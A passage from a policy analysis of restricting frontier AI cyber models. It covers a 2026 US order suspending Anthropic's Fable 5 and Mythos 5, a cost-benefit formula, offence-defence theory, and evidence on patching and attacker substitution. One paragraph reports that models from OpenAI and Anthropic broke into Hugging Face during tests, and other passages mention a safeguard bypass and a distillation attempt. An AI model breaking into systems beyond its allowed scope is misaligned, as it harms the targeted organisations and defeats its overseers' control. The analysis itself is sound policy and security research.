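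The signatories' claim about defenders is right for Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. It is weaker for Fable 5. The public had used Fable for only three days, so few security teams can have depended on it, and the signatories wrote that its strict guardrails had become a "source of humor" among specialists. Defenders also kept access to Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some still had the older Mythos Preview, and The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security firm, confirmed their access.

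There is good evidence that attackers could have got what Amazon's technique produced from other models. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the signatories also said that other models had the same ability. The evidence does not cover fully autonomous attacks, which Stamos said only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could carry out.

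These two arguments are in tension. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. If so, defenders as well as attackers could have switched to another model, and the order would have done little to either side. Defenders might still have lost more if switching is harder for them, which is plausible but needs evidence. A bank, for example, has to approve a new supplier and rebuild its process, while a criminal can just try another model.

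Attackers could use Fable 5, but they could also get the behaviour Amazon found in it from other models, so removing it prevented little harm. Mythos 5 was harder to replace, but Anthropic had given it only to vetted defenders. Removing it prevented harm only if one of those defenders would have misused it or let it leak.

Katie Moussouris, a security executive who signed the letter, had reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and supported the other signatories on the size of the risk. She told Axios that the researchers found the vulnerabilities by asking questions ordinary defenders would ask. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the vulnerabilities it had seen as minor and already known.

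However, a minor bypass can be an early sign of a broader weakness. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a way to unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities. This made a major failure less likely, but Anthropic expects someone to find a general bypass eventually.

### The government's reasons

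The administration was worried about the capabilities that the safeguards blocked. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level, and that models at that level would have to go through the administration first so it could make sure its own systems were adequately protected. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the order singled out one company. Weaker models could reproduce Amazon's findings, but completely bypassing Fable's safeguards would give attackers much more than doing the same to a weaker model.

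There is little evidence that Amazon came close to a complete bypass. Anthropic reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and named the centre as the part of the department that assesses models. It is unclear what the centre advised before Lutnick sent the letter.

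Sacks described the danger as much more serious, saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Another source told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. If officials honestly believed this, a short pause for Fable was defensible, since it would have harmed defenders little while testers checked the claim. Anthropic produced a fix within about two weeks. But the bypass was not a good reason to remove Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately given to trusted partners with fewer safeguards.

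The government also feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would misuse the models, according to DW. Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, but such blocks can fail. According to Parameter, Semafor reported that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and that US agencies feared the group would copy the model's abilities by distillation. If the report is right, it helps to explain why the government included Mythos 5 in the order and distrusted the company's screening. But better identity checks and monitoring for mass querying would have addressed this danger more directly than a ban on every foreign national. The new classifier was aimed at Amazon's technique and would not prevent distillation.

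The government therefore had a respectable case for briefly pausing Fable and a weak one for a worldwide rule based on nationality.

### What agencies and allies lost

The order did not bar American officials from using the models, but parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does, had lost Mythos because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing. A review that included the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, might have caught the problem before the order went out.

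It is less clear whether the shutdown affected CISA, which may have gained full access to Mythos only after the models had returned.

The order caught the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) off guard, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. ENISA learned that it would not get the access Anthropic had offered it only weeks before.

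The damage to trust may outlast the interruption. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that foreign governments and businesses learned from the order that dependence on American AI is risky. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised it as available without borders. The order gave Z.ai a strong sales argument, but it did not create this competitor, since Z.ai can't have built the model in a day.

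Nobody appears to have measured how much defensive work the shutdown prevented. Defense One reports only that it "could disrupt" some of the NSA's work, and Axios describes allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted" without giving figures. A useful study would count the flaws that the same teams confirmed and fixed before, during and after the shutdown, and ideally compare them with firms that kept Mythos Preview. An 18-day gap might hardly matter to a team with months of old code to scan, but it could be serious for one investigating a live intrusion.

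There is even less evidence about biology. Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as an exceptional model for scientific research, so laboratories lost it too. But the dispute was about cyber capabilities, and the main accounts describe no effect on vaccine work or disease surveillance. A laboratory on a multi-year project might easily wait 18 days for a model, but a team responding to a new outbreak might not be able to wait that long.

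## A simple model of the trade-off

A short formula puts the attacks a rule stops and the defence it costs in the same units, so that a policymaker can compare one step of the ladder with the next:

net benefit of step s = L · a(s) · (1 − u) − V · k(s) · (1 − x)

The part before the minus sign is the harm the step prevents, and the part after it is the defence the step costs.

- L is the loss a country expects each year from AI-aided attacks if it takes none of the steps.
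- a(s) is the share of that loss that step s would stop if attackers had no other model to turn to.
- u is the share of the attackers affected who substitute, meaning that they switch to another model that serves nearly as well. Only the remaining 1 − u counts as prevented.
- V is the yearly value of defensive use: the losses that defenders avert with the models and could not avert with their next best tools.
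- k(s) is the share of defenders' access that step s blocks.
- x is the share of the blocked value that an exemption restores.

L and V can be in any unit, such as millions of pounds a year, as long as both use the same one. The other four quantities lie between 0 and 1.

A government should go up a step only while the net benefit rises, not merely while it is positive.

The substitution share u is an average over different kinds of attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical analysis of how to release AI models, separates sophisticated attackers from opportunistic ones. A state agency can steal a restricted model, train its own model on the restricted model's answers, or buy access through a middleman. An opportunist mostly uses whatever is easy to get. The average should therefore give more weight to the attackers who would do more damage.

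Defenders can switch models too, so V includes only what their next best tools could not do. The British code-scanning sessions suggest that the leading model adds little to V for routine scanning, though it may add more for confirming exploits.

Reporting duties and required testing fit the formula less well than the three higher steps because they stop few attacks by themselves and block little access. They are mainly useful for the information they provide, including better estimates of the quantities in the formula.

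### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose expected losses are 100 a year in both cyber security and biology. Required safeguards would prevent 30% of these losses if attackers had no substitutes, and would block 10% of defensive use. For restricted release the figures are 60% and 50%, and for prohibition 80% and 100%.

In cyber security, 60% of attackers substitute, defensive use is worth 80 a year, and an exemption restores 40% of what the rule blocks. In biology, 40% substitute, defensive use is worth 20, and the exemption restores 80%. Prohibition applies to everyone, so it has no exemption and x is zero.

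In cyber security, for example, restricted release would prevent losses of 60 if attackers had no alternative, but 60% of them switch to one, so it prevents only 24. It also blocks half of the defensive use. That half is worth 40, and the exemption restores 16 of it, so defenders lose 24 and the net benefit is zero.

| Case | Required safeguards | Restricted release | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
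| Cyber (u = 0.6, V = 80, x = 0.4) | 7.2 | 0 | −48 |
| Cyber with a better exemption (x = 0.8) | 10.4 | 16 | −48 |
| Biology (u = 0.4, V = 20, x = 0.8) | 17.6 | 34 | 28 |
| Biology with easier substitution (u = 0.9) | 2.6 | 4 | −12 |

With the original numbers, a government should stop at required safeguards in cyber security and go on to restricted release in biology. A prohibition in biology would be better than doing nothing but worse than restricted release, because it would prevent 12 more units of harm than restricted release while defenders would lose 18 more.

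If a better cyber exemption restored more than 62.5% of the blocked value, restricted release would beat required safeguards, and both fields should have the same rule. The substitution share matters less. Even if only 40% of cyber attackers could switch, as in the biology case, required safeguards would remain slightly ahead, at 13.2 against 12.

With easier substitution in biology, restricted release still ranks first, but its lead over required safeguards falls from 16.4 to 1.4. The cost of vetting users could easily exceed that lead. Prohibition would rank above restricted release only if fewer than 10% of attackers could substitute.

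The evidence in each field gives, at best, ranges for the real values. The formula can still show which uncertain number is worth measuring. In this cyber example, an official would learn more from a trial of the exemption than from another study of how many attackers switch.

### Where the idea comes from

The trade-off predates current models. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied that attackers could build their own version and that defenders needed to study the threat. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) noted that these arguments came from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. The paper asked whether the same reasoning worked for AI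 research.

Their answer was a list of factors that decide whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more. One is "counterfactual possession", meaning whether an attacker would get the knowledge anyway, which corresponds to u. Another is whether the attacker can understand and apply it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use the research but not to discover it themselves. The list also includes three factors for defenders, all of which affect V: whether they already have the knowledge, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

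Software does well on this list. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates spread it. Biological viruses do worse because some are very hard to vaccinate against, and Shevlane and Dafoe give HIV as an example. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. That conclusion was about research papers, code and model files, so it applies less directly to models that a company hosts.

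They also made a point that matters for estimating u. Researchers often say that publication does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this argument should not count, since every group could make it, and that researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

For a government, u depends on whom the rule covers. The June 2026 export order left attackers several other models, so u was high. A rule for every American developer would have removed some of those substitutes, but not Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2. A policymaker should therefore estimate u by counting only the models that would remain available under the proposed rule.

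### The offence–defence balance

The balance between offence and defence is how easy it is to carry out attacks compared with defending against them. International relations scholars first used the idea to explain wars over territory, and some expressed it as a fixed ratio. For example, if an attacker has to spend three million dollars to defeat a defender who spends one million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, objected that the ratio can change when both sides spend more.

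They illustrated this with zero-days, which in their analysis are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, each at random. The attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N zero-days. With ten flaws in total, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
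| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, better tools on both sides help the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Further improvements help the defender, who by then has found nearly every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps that an invader can break through, but a large enough army can cover the whole front.

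This complicates the case for restricting a model that both sides would use. Limiting each side to finding two flaws would be better than letting both find five, but worse than letting both find nine. The right policy might therefore be to restrict a moderately capable tool and release a very capable one, which is the opposite of how most safety rules work. To apply such a policy, a government would have to know where it was on the curve, but it cannot count the flaws that nobody has found.

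The calculation also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently and that programmers add no new ones. If attackers and defenders use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders. New flaws in new code hurt defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects, more practically, that the later, favourable part of the curve helps only if companies invest in defence. A small hospital that never scans its systems gets none of the benefit, while its attackers still get better tools.

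Finding a flaw is also only the start of fixing it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which an attacker and a defender race over up to three flaws. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to write a working exploit, either by finding the flaw or by working backwards from the patch. When both sides upgraded together from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's overall position barely changed.

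That result looks worse for defenders than the zero-day calculation does, probably because in the game AI helps developers write patches faster but doesn't make users install them sooner. The zero-day calculation leaves out installation. AI might therefore help defenders more with a service that updates itself than with medical equipment that a technician has to visit.

In biology it is less clear that enough investment would eventually favour defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks to future work. In their general account, defenders gain the advantage at high levels of investment if they can cover every route of attack. Nobody can prepare a vaccine for every possible virus, though some defences, such as good masks and ventilation, work against many pathogens at once. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable protein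 predictor might not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker one. If so, giving defenders the best model would not be enough to protect them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity, but a single study is weak support for a general rule.

The term "offence-defence balance" can cause confusion. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use it to mean the likelihood of attack, the extent of damage and the difficulty of attacking, among other things. It concludes that finding policies that move the balance towards defence is probably more useful than working out which side is ahead. In line with this, the formula compares the effects of adding a rule. Even in a field that favours attackers overall, a particular restriction can do more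 harm to defenders than to attackers.

### Head starts

Many restrictions delay attackers rather than stop them. A delay helps most if defenders can finish their fixes before attackers get a similar model, because any systems not fixed by then will still be exposed.

Commey turns this condition into a probability. Suppose that selected defenders get a model at once and everyone else gets it after τ years. Defenders finish their fixes at an average rate of μ per year, so the average time they need is 1/μ. Attackers find a substitute at rate λ, which takes them 1/λ years on average. If both rates stay constant, the chance that defenders finish before attackers have either a substitute or the public version is:

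μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In another example with invented numbers, a software firm needs three months on average to test and install its fixes, and attackers need a year on average to find a substitute. With a six-month head start, the firm has about a 73% chance of finishing in time.

In one of Commey's examples, by contrast, defenders need two years on average, attackers need three months, and the planned head start is a year, but the chance of success is only 11%. Making the restriction permanent would hardly help, because attackers would still find a substitute first in eight cases out of nine. The length of a head start by itself therefore shows very little about the chance of success.

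The idea resembles the deadline, commonly 90 days, that security researchers give a software maker before they publish a flaw. Landolt and colleagues trace the theory to a 2008 analysis by Arora, Telang and Xu, who found that the best deadline is long enough for the maker to write a patch and short enough to make it hurry. AI weakens this arrangement, because attackers can now find the same flaw more easily and turn a published patch into an exploit within hours. Landolt and colleagues therefore want developers to give defenders early access to the model itself.

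In their game, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks with two flaws at stake and 12 weeks with one. The 24-week head start reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. A complete embargo did worse because it also held back defenders.

The finding that defenders should get some head start is more believable than the estimate of how long it should last. Some head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations for each new model. But the estimates of what each AI model can do came from five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, and the researchers had to assume how much is lost through delay. The game also has a single defender, who either has the new model or does not. In practice, only some organisations get a head start, and those left out may be the slowest to make repairs.

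A restriction can even put the excluded defenders behind the attackers. Commey shows that if both groups find substitutes at constant rates and attackers find them faster, attackers get more time using the capability. This could happen if defenders, such as banks, are slow to approve new suppliers.

This doesn't prove that the developer should release the model to everyone. Opportunists have few substitutes, so they would gain almost the full benefit of a release. In Commey's simulations, keeping the model under the developer's control was the best policy in 2.5% of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of the cases with the most. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

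u also rises over time. Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers gives them a 61% chance of having a substitute after one year and 85% after two. With u at 0.85 in the first cyber example, restricted release falls from 0 to −15, and even required safeguards fall just below zero. V would also fall as defenders found other models, so the true change might be smaller. A rule that was right when it came into force can become harmful without any change to its text, which is a good reason to give it an expiry date.

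### What the formula leaves out

L is an average, so a rare catastrophe can count the same as a small, certain loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing 50,000 adds 50 to L, as does a certain loss of 50. A government might reasonably give up far more to avoid the catastrophe, because the country might never recover from it. This matters most in biology, where a single pandemic could account for nearly all of the expected loss. An analyst can give very large losses extra weight, but how much weight to give them is a moral and political judgement.

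The example uses the same u for every step, but a stricter rule gives attackers more reason to look for a substitute and criminals more reason to sell one. If restricted release raised u from 0.6 to 0.7 in the first cyber case, its net benefit would fall from 0 to −6.

L and V also affect each other. When a rule stops many attacks, defenders have fewer left to prevent and V falls. When attackers get better tools, V rises. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries accepts "a security deficit it cannot afford". On this view, the value of a defensive tool depends on what the other side has, so an estimate of V made before a major foreign release could be badly out of date.

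The formula covers one year and one set of models, so it misses later effects such as slower development at home and lost trust among allies. A strict rule might also push developers to build safeguards that block fewer defenders, which would lower k the next time.

Finally, V includes only defensive work and leaves out the wider benefits of science. Shevlane and Dafoe left them out too, and warned that their framework should be only one input to a decision. The omission can change which policy looks better. Suppose the biology rules also blocked ordinary medical research worth 100 a year, and the exemption for defenders did not cover it. The net benefit of restricted release would drop from 34 to −16, while required safeguards would still be worth 7.6.

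## Cyber: attacks prevented and defences lost

To apply the formula to cyber security, a policymaker needs estimates of what defenders gain from the models (V), what share of the harm a rule would stop (a) and how many attackers could switch to another model (u). Many estimates of defenders' gains exist, though most come from the companies that sell the models. There is less evidence on attackers because criminals don't publish their results.

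### From a flaw to an installed fix

A Claude model found a minor mistake in OpenSC, free software that lets computers work with smart cards, such as identity cards. One of OpenSC's functions copied a value from a settings file into 32 bytes of memory without checking the value's length. Anthropic (2026) includes the mistake in a public list of flaws.

Such a line is only a suspected flaw. To confirm it, a tester writes a settings file with a value longer than 32 bytes and runs the program. If the program crashes, the flaw is real. The tester then checks whether the extra bytes could do something worse, such as run commands of the tester's choosing, because that determines how urgent the repair is. An attacker would take the same steps, and could develop the defender's test file into an attack.

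The attacker's and defender's work differs only after this point. The attacker makes the exploit reliable and looks for a victim. The defender reports the flaw to the maintainer (the person or team responsible for the code), who writes a patch for users to install. In this case, the patch is a check on the length.

Models have made it much faster to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that handles video, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. Models also help confirm flaws by developing exploits for them. Anthropic says Mythos Preview developed many of its exploits without human steering.

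The later steps can still go only as fast as people can do them. Anthropic uses six outside security firms to reproduce its models' findings and judge how serious they are, and it calls this human review the "rate limiting step". Maintainers and the administrators who install a patch also have to check that it breaks nothing else. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024. AI can help with some repairs, but *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, finds that the strongest results so far come from pilots and controlled tests.

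Safeguards that stop a model from writing exploits also make it harder for defenders to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. If the model can scan code but can't test what it finds, defenders get a long list of possible flaws to check by hand. This adds work at a stage where skilled people are already scarce.

### What defenders have gained

The largest numbers come from Project Glasswing. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and its own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 released patches, or about seven for every hundred vulnerabilities, though one patch can fix several.

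These figures come from a vendor, and the partners' share is based on a survey of only 33 organisations. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products quietly.

For open-source software, Anthropic publishes a count of each stage. The latest one covers findings up to 2 November 2026.

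| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 skipped the outside review stage and went straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

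*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes, with just 15 added since early September, and calls the result "a staggering failure". It uses Anthropic's public ledger, which has a separate entry for each finding and omits most details until the maintainer has had time to respond. That delay probably explains much of the gap between 217 and the 629 fixes in Anthropic's summary. VulnCheck had found a similar gap in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the summary showed 421. By the summary count, maintainers patched another 208 flaws in the following two months, so the 15 fixes added to the ledger are a poor guide to the pace of repair. But even the 629 fixes cover only 12% of the flaws reported.

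VulnCheck's doubts about the quality of unchecked reports are better supported. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published OSS Scanner reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to judge the other nine. This is only one project, but it shows how much work can fall on maintainers when nobody filters the findings first.

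VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. However, attackers exploit only a small fraction of all published flaws, and vendors may have released patches for some of the 442 before attackers learned of them. One would expect a low count if the flaws were unimportant, but also if the programme were working.

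Mozilla's results are closer to a measure of uplift. Its team found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Techzine. The comparison is imperfect because the code had changed and the team may have searched harder the second time, but it suggests that a better model can greatly help people who already know their software well.

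In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check. Another of Anthropic's figures gives him some support. CyberScoop reports that by May, companies had used Anthropic's Claude Security product to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. This is over three times the number of open-source patches in Anthropic's November count. The difference probably has less to do with the models than with who does the repairs, because the companies had paid staff fixing their own code.

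ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' networks, reported in November 2026 on a review that used several frontier models to examine 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. The 95% figure comes from OpenAI, which supplied some of the models and does not say how many flaws maintainers fixed. The contrast with curl suggests that combining models with human expertise spares maintainers many false alarms, though the two efforts covered different software.

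OpenAI also describes two smaller cases in which the repairs are clear. ENISA found four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions, and all four now have published fixes. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, found six vulnerabilities in the software that runs MikroTik's routers. MikroTik released patches, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had observed.

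NATO has used as many as 300 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in one month. This figure, also from OpenAI, shows heavy use but not how many flaws NATO's defenders repaired or how many intrusions they caught.

The British government has a better record of fixing flaws than the open-source programmes. Departments patched the 400 or so flaws found at the weekly code-scanning sessions, Infosecurity Magazine reports. By October two pilots had helped to find and fix more than 1,000, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, and by December Project Dromos had found over 1,300. These figures come from the government, which is not selling a model but does want its programme to look successful.

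None of these programmes compared its results with those of a similar team that lacked the restricted model, so they don't give a value for V. Mozilla's comparison suggests that the best models can add a lot. The British finding that near-frontier models scan about as well as the best ones, and the output of Claude Security, suggest that defenders could do much of the work without the best models. V is therefore probably large for AI models in general but smaller for the few that a government might restrict.

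### Why repairs fall behind

The backlog of unpatched flaws reported by Anthropic has grown even though maintainers are fixing more flaws. By 22 May 2026 the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source software, of which 97 had patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The number without a patch rose from about 1,500 in May to almost 4,500 in November.

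Even if every fix made by November had gone to a flaw reported by 22 May, about six in ten of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. The true proportion may be somewhat different, because Anthropic later removed many reported findings from its totals as duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Some maintainers may also have decided that a flaw wasn't worth fixing.

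Many maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with poor-quality bug reports written by AI. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to Anthropic's May update, quoted by longform.social. Only 75 of the 530 most serious flaws reported by then had patches.

Most of the help on offer is access to AI models. Anthropic launched Glasswing with up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August the company added a $35 million fund, also in credits, to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities. Credits can help a maintainer draft and test patches, but they do not pay for the hours needed to review them. ENISA (2026) recommends moving resources from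 finding flaws to prioritising them and fixing them faster.

A released patch protects only those who install it, and Anthropic does not claim to know how widely organisations have installed the 629 patches. Ee and Kraprayoon expect the worst delays at hospitals, utilities and ports, which often run old systems with few security staff and cannot easily shut them down for an update. A water company, for example, may wait for planned maintenance before installing a patch.

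Better management can shorten these delays. The British government says its central monitoring service helped cut the time departments take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The service finds weaknesses and follows up on repairs. Ministers do not credit frontier models for the improvement, so departments could keep this gain even if they lost access to the newest model.

### Attacks a restriction could stop

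Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. By April 2026 Mythos Preview had completed one of the institute's two ranges, and by late May it was the first model to complete both, according to Techzine. The institute also finds that the length of cyber tasks models can complete without help is doubling over months rather than years, according to an action plan from the Council of the EU.

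These tests show which capabilities a restriction might keep from an attacker, but not how much harm it would prevent. Success in a simulated network doesn't establish how often a criminal using the same model would break into a real company, where staff may notice and respond, or how much damage would follow.

Attackers have used both closed and open-weight models in the documented cases. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude, a closed model, to coordinate AI agents in a spying campaign. CSIS expects skilled attackers to use this method more often. A year after Anthropic's report, CrowdStrike researchers said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg. DeepSeek is Chinese and publishes its weights, so tighter rules for American developers would not have stopped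 those attacks.

The number of such cases is a poor guide to which models attackers prefer. Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude, so it may discover and report misuse, but nobody can monitor a hacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine. Investigators may find traces of such a model after an attack, but they will miss many cases.

Some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 had no human attacker. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into Hugging Face and other organisations during tests. Rules for secure testing might have prevented these incidents. Restricted release, the fourth step of the ladder, would not have, because it controls who can use a model after the developer has tested it.

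Ordinary criminals seem to have gained less so far. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) says that threat reports from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and an NCSC assessment, show attackers mostly using AI to improve familiar methods, especially gathering information on targets and tricking people. He adds that AI able to write convincing scam messages has been widely available for years without transforming attackers' operations. He published this on 1 July, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before the attack on Hugging Face. His evidence is good for the models criminals had already used, but it can't show what they would do with a model that can run a whole attack. The main purpose of a strict limit is to keep such a model from them.

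Current evidence suggests that rules on the strongest closed models would have stopped a small share of past attacks. Such rules could stop a much larger share of future attacks if criminals learn to hand over whole operations to a model.

### How soon attackers can switch

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills. Ee and Kraprayoon put the usual lag of open-weight models at about eight months. Anthropic expected abilities like those of Mythos to become more common within six to twelve months, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. CSIS reports that, by most assessments, China either can already match the leading American cyber models or is less than a year from doing so.

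Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If the lag for that model fell within the institute's range, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between August and November. But the range is based on only two models, so it is weak evidence about a third. An open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview on short tasks may also still fail in a long attack that requires dozens of correct steps.

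The substitution share u depends on the skill and the date. It was already close to one for the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found with Fable 5, since much weaker models could find them too. It was low for running a complete attack when Mythos Preview appeared, because few other models could do that. Restricting the hardest skills could therefore prevent real harm for some months, while restricting routine flaw-finding would mostly inconvenience defenders.

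Whether those months are enough depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose attackers take five and a half months on average to find a substitute, the middle of the institute's range, and the restriction stays in place throughout. Commey's race formula then gives an organisation that needs eight days on average to make its repairs a 95% chance of finishing first, and one that needs a year a 31% chance. The eight days are the British government's time for fixing weaknesses it has already identified, and exclude the time needed to find them. The year is an assumption, though the backlog of open-source flaws makes it plausible for many projects.

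### China's draft export rules

These estimates assume that Chinese companies will keep publishing strong models. That became less certain on 16 October 2026, when China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26 (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). It would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

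The core technology of a large general model would need a licence if the model passed any one of three thresholds:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold, and only four had reached the second. The third is so broad that it could cover many more.

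The proposal leaves a lot of room for open-weight models. A commerce ministry spokesperson said it would not cover technology that is already public, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Exports for open-source development could get automatic licences, though The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the government would treat deploying a covered model abroad as an export. The ministries took comments for a month and required exporters to register the listed technologies in the meantime. In November the ban was still a proposal.

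In the short run, the draft could help attackers. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to release their largest models before the rules become final, because weights that are already public would be exempt. No later rule can recall weights that people have already downloaded. An export ban also would not stop the Chinese state from using Chinese models.

Chinese developers have begun to hold back some abilities themselves. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private. Leaving material about attacks out of a model's training may be harder to undo than training it to refuse, since the model never learns the skill properly. But someone with the weights can still train the model further, and Saxe expects attackers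 to do so. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, thinks the method is a good compromise but "not perfect".

If these changes last, u will rise more slowly and a restriction on American models will prevent more harm. The changes will also hurt defenders who, like Hugging Face, fall back on a Chinese open-weight model when American ones refuse. Bloomberg's reporters write that the new Chinese models are better at defence though weaker at offence. That may be true for drafting patches or spotting suspicious activity, but the combination is harder to achieve for confirming an exploit, since attackers need the same skill.

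### Wide access or a head start

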